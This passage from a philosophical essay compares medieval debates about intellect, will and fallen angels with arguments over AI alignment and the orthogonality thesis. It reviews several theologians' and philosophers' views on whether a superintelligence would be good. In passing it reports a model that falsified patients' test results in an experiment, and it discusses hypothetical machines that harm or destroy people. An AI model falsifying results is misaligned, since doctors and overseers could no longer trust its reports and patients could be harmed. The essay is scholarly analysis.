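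The argument is convincing for a machine that does not care about morality at all. Carlsmith does not discuss the possibility, which Swinburne accepts for human beings, that moral knowledge always brings some motive but not always the strongest one. A machine with such a motive might still take the bridges, but it would prefer to take them when nobody was on them. Realism would then be somewhat reassuring, but not enough to make anyone feel safe.

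The remark about demons fits Scotus's devil, who saw the rule and ignored it, better than Aquinas's devil, who failed to consider it. Carlsmith discusses neither theologian, however. He takes his demons from C. S. Lewis and the theologian David Bentley Hart, who, as he understands them, blame free demons for the suffering of animals before human beings existed.

### Does Christianity reject the orthogonality thesis?

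Religious transhumanists, who hope that technology will help people become more than human, took an early interest in Bostrom's thesis. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), Lincoln Cannon suggested that every life-affirming theology implicitly aims at superintelligence. Micah Redding, a software developer who directs the Christian Transhumanist Association, argues in *Playing God*, a talk about theology and AI, that the Catholic and Orthodox traditions reject the orthogonality thesis because for them "intelligence itself is alignment".

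He first argues from the Christian belief that the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit do everything together. He then quotes Hart, who says that a rational will longs for the good more as it knows the good better. Finally, he cites the end of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, where Dante sees God and finds that love has turned his desire and will towards God's.

The argument from the Trinity concerns a single God, so we can't infer from it how separate created minds will behave. Dante's vision is better evidence, since Aquinas thought that nobody who sees God directly can turn away from him. But the angels who fell had not yet seen God, and they were already far more intelligent than Dante. On Aquinas's account, seeing God is what makes a creature's will secure, and no creature can achieve this through its own intelligence. A superintelligent machine would therefore be, at best, in the position of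 the angels before they chose whether to turn away from God.

Redding presents the intellectualist side of a dispute among Christians as the Christian view. Redding does not mention Scotus or Ockham, who were also Catholic theologians. Ockham would have rejected the lesson that Redding draws from Dante, since he thought that someone could hate God even while seeing him directly. The Church has not consistently supported either side, as the condemnation of 1277 and the Paris masters' proposition show.

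Redding recognizes that the devil is a problem for his argument, since one brilliant angel with a bad will would be enough to support the orthogonality thesis. He replies that "Satan is not a superintelligence at all", but something like an animal, a virus or a parasite. He calls this a kind of consensus answer, citing the biblical scholar N. T. Wright, who calls Satan a "sub-personal force", and the Catholic thinker René Girard, who says that Satan has no real being and lives as a parasite on human beings. Dante's Satan is a monster stuck in ice, which his own beating wings keep frozen.

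This was not the consensus of the scholastics. They thought the devil was a person with an excellent intellect, and even Anselm, who agreed that evil is a lack, thought the devil's greedy will was real. Dante's monster shows at most what Satan became, so Redding still has to explain how an angel with a superb mind went wrong.

Even if Redding were right about Satan, we would have little reason to worry less about AI. A virus has no intelligence and can kill millions of people. We still have to stop a machine that plans well and harms people, even if we decide it is only a parasite.

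Redding advises developers to bring an AI into relationships of reason, trust and love, in which good ideas can spread. Redding advises against trying to write fixed drives into it, because these would mutate away over a few generations. This advice draws on biology. The biologist Richard Dawkins distinguishes an organism's own genes from a parasite's by how they reach the next generation. The organism's genes all depend on its having offspring, so they tend to cooperate, while a parasite that spreads from host to host can do well by damaging its host. The physicist David Deutsch applies this distinction to ideas. Some spread because people examine them and find them true or useful, and others spread by making people less able to examine them.

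This may be good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with Redding's theology. If intelligence were itself alignment, a sufficiently intelligent machine would not need good company. In his biological argument, Redding also assumes that goals drift as systems copy one another, whereas Häggström argued that a superintelligence would protect its goals.

### Costa on voluntarist machines

Gonçalo Costa teaches a course on the philosophy of Aquinas on his website. Writing as The Respectable Thomist in *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, he says that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, in which clever machines turn on humanity, portray voluntarism rather than real intelligence. In voluntarism, the will wants whatever it wants and the intellect only calculates how to get it. Costa holds that a true intellect grasps what things are, including what is good, so it would see much more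 clearly than we do that exterminating the human race is evil. He adds that denying this implies that Hitler's conclusions were rational.

Costa traces the view he dislikes to the decline of scholasticism, and names Descartes, Hobbes and Nietzsche. Followers of Aquinas, such as Feser in *Voluntarism and PSR* (2014), more often associate voluntarism with Scotus and Ockham. Feser says that voluntarists tend to see people as wills that have intellects, but admits that this is an oversimplification. The machine in the films is a poor example of a medieval voluntarist's will, because it cannot hold back from pursuing what it wants. It is more like Scotus's imaginary angel who has only the affection for advantage. Costa's description fits Hobbes and Hume much better.

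He also does not discuss the devil. He says that the will follows the intellect's judgement as long as passions do not dominate us, but Aquinas's devil had no passions and chose wrongly.

More seriously, Costa changes the meaning of "intelligence". If a mind is intelligent only when it grasps what is good, a machine that kills everyone to make paperclips is not intelligent. Bostrom could accept this definition and call the machine's ability "planning" instead, and the machine would be just as dangerous. Bostrom also does not have to say that Hitler was rational, because a person can pursue an evil and irrational aim with great skill.

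Costa has a reason for his definition, since Aquinas thought that the intellect grasps the natures of things and does more than calculate. But Costa also thinks that no machine could have such an intellect. In that case, no machine will ever see that killing people is evil, and his argument gives us no reason to expect restraint from one. He concludes that he can be at rest, since a real artificial intelligence cannot exist and would not wipe us out if it did. It would have made more sense to worry about AI that lacks such an intellect. He also denies that AI can discern mathematical laws, which is hard to maintain now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

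The Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education start from a similar view of the intellect in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), but draw a more cautious conclusion. They say that people who call AI intelligent are talking about the tasks it can perform, whereas human intelligence is oriented towards "the True and the Good". They conclude that only human beings are moral agents, and that people can direct AI to good or bad ends, like anything else they make. They also warn that people may lose control of systems that learn increasingly by themselves. Their caution follows better from Aquinas's view of the intellect than Costa's reassurance does, because if machines have no grasp of the good, somebody else has to make sure that they serve it.

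Later Catholic writing on the subject adds little to the comparison. The International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) mainly responds to transhumanism and posthumanism. Mares (2026) reports its warning that people who put total trust in machines may replace the living God with a "virtual God". Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, argues that people have a duty to make sure AI never becomes their master. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he bases his case on human agency and oversight, not on a theory of intellect and will.

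### Angels as a standard for intelligence

Of these writers, Dhananjay Jagannathan uses Aquinas most carefully. He is a philosopher who taught a university seminar on Aquinas's treatise on the angels. He describes himself as an AI sceptic, but worried that he was just prejudiced in favour of creatures like us. In *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence* (2024), he therefore looks for an account of intelligence that does not depend on having a human body. Angels are useful for this because they have no bodies.

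For Aquinas, understanding something means grasping its nature. Someone who understands horses knows what a horse is, as well as facts about particular horses. People reach this understanding slowly, by investigating and reasoning, while angels have it from the moment God creates them. Jagannathan thinks that chatbots only recombine human descriptions of the world and do not try to grasp the world itself, though their instant answers may make them look like angels. He also thinks they have no purposes of their own. He compares their output to an echo in a cave, which is not the rocks speaking.

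Aquinas also held that angels do not literally speak to people, because speech requires a body. They only produce the sounds of speech. Jagannathan compares this with a chatbot's imitation of human writing. The comparison does not entirely help his case. Aquinas's angels have superb minds even though their speech is an imitation, so a machine's imitation of human language does not settle whether the machine understands it.

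Jagannathan dismisses the worry about alignment and blames the industry for AI's problems. But a machine without purposes of its own can still do harm, as a model did when it falsified patients' test results in Li and colleagues' experiment. Jagannathan also says that every mind has a will and sets its own goals. If so, a real superhuman mind would set its own goals too, and he gives no reason to think it would choose good ones.

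In a second essay, *demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (2025), Jagannathan describes Aquinas's demons as intellectual creatures who refused God's friendship because they wanted to be the source of their own happiness. This is a better account of Aquinas than Redding's parasite. It also gives an example of a superhuman mind with a bad goal, though Jagannathan does not use it that way. He compares demonic possession to the way smartphones and AI-generated text take over people's attention, and says the alignment problem interests him as a fan of science fiction.

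Academic articles on Aquinas and AI have mostly addressed other questions. *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology* argues that computers can never come close to the immediate understanding that angels have. In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek thinks a case can be made that an AI could be virtuous if virtue is only a stable and reliable disposition to use some ability well, but he considers virtue in Aquinas's fuller sense highly unlikely. A reliable disposition to leave people alone would be enough for someone who is afraid of the paperclip machine.

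### Responsibility and perfection

In *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem* (2024), Mike Kirby and David Danks, professors of computing and philosophy, apply the medieval distinction between intellect and will to a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian. They explain that on a rainy day you use your intellect to decide to take an umbrella, and your will to pick the red one over the blue one. They suggest that developers give the taxi its "intellect" by choosing how it learns and responds, and that its "will" is whatever selects among the remaining options. In their view, the developers are responsible for the accident if they specified exactly what the taxi should do at a crossing, but the taxi is responsible if it learned something the developers did not intend.

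This is a helpful way to sort the causes of an accident, but Scotus would not have called the second cause a will. Kirby and Danks say that such systems are essentially deterministic. That would make the taxi a nature in Scotus's sense, like the hot oven, even if nobody can predict what it will do. An intellectualist such as Godfrey of Fontaines might accept a will that something else determines, but he would expect it to follow a judgement about what is good.

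Barta's draft paper *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence* (2023) starts from God's attributes instead. Theologians say that God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and some philosophers argue that nothing could be all three. Barta thinks the combination is even harder for a machine. Physical designs usually involve trade-offs. The fastest car, for example, is rarely the cheapest to run. Likewise, the most knowledgeable machine possible will probably not be the best behaved. It might even discover that there are no moral truths and stop caring about people.

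Swinburne would reply that knowing what is good gives a mind a motive to do it, so knowledge and goodness are not related in the way speed and economy are. Barta accepts that two qualities can reach their maximum together, but assumes that they do not unless someone proves otherwise. This assumption puts the burden of proof on intellectualists without answering their argument. Even if maximum knowledge and maximum goodness were incompatible, a slightly less knowledgeable machine could still be very good.

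### Plato's question about a godlike AI

Interfluidity's *Alignment is the problem of God's love* (2023) argues that powerful AIs with wills of their own would be indistinguishable from gods. The essay calls the alignment problem insoluble, partly because people have argued about it for centuries without a satisfying answer. But the scholastics' failure to agree is weak evidence that engineers will fail, because the scholastics already believed that God was good and were trying to explain how, whereas engineers have to design the AI.

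Gregory Kaebnick, director of research at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, also took the comparison with God seriously in his 2026 essay *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* Pope Leo XIV had warned in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* that treating AI as a replacement for God is idolatry. A founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers, told a reporter that AI does displace God and is at least "analogous to the Second Coming". Kaebnick asked whether anyone could demand anything of an AI that replaced God. Adapting Plato's question from the *Euthyphro*, he also asked whether things would be good because the AI chose them, or whether it would choose them because they were good.

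Kaebnick argues that the question does not apply to AI. Believers can hardly imagine God choosing something bad, but anyone can imagine an AI doing so, and its choice would not make the bad thing good. He concludes that people should regulate AI whether or not it resembles God.

He is right that an AI's choices would not make things good, and even a medieval voluntarist could agree. Ockham thought people should obey God because God is the highest good, and a powerful machine has no similar claim to obedience. Treating its choices as good simply because nobody could resist it would mean accepting the idea of justice that Leibniz criticized as a tyrant's.

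Kaebnick spends less time on whether an AI would choose things because they are good. He asks why anyone should assume this, but does not consider the intellectualist's answer that the AI would understand what is good. This omission affects his account of the enthusiasts at AGI House. He thinks that people who expect to welcome whatever AI does must believe that its choices will make things good. They could instead believe, as Yudkowsky did in 1997, that a superintelligence will find out what is good and do it.
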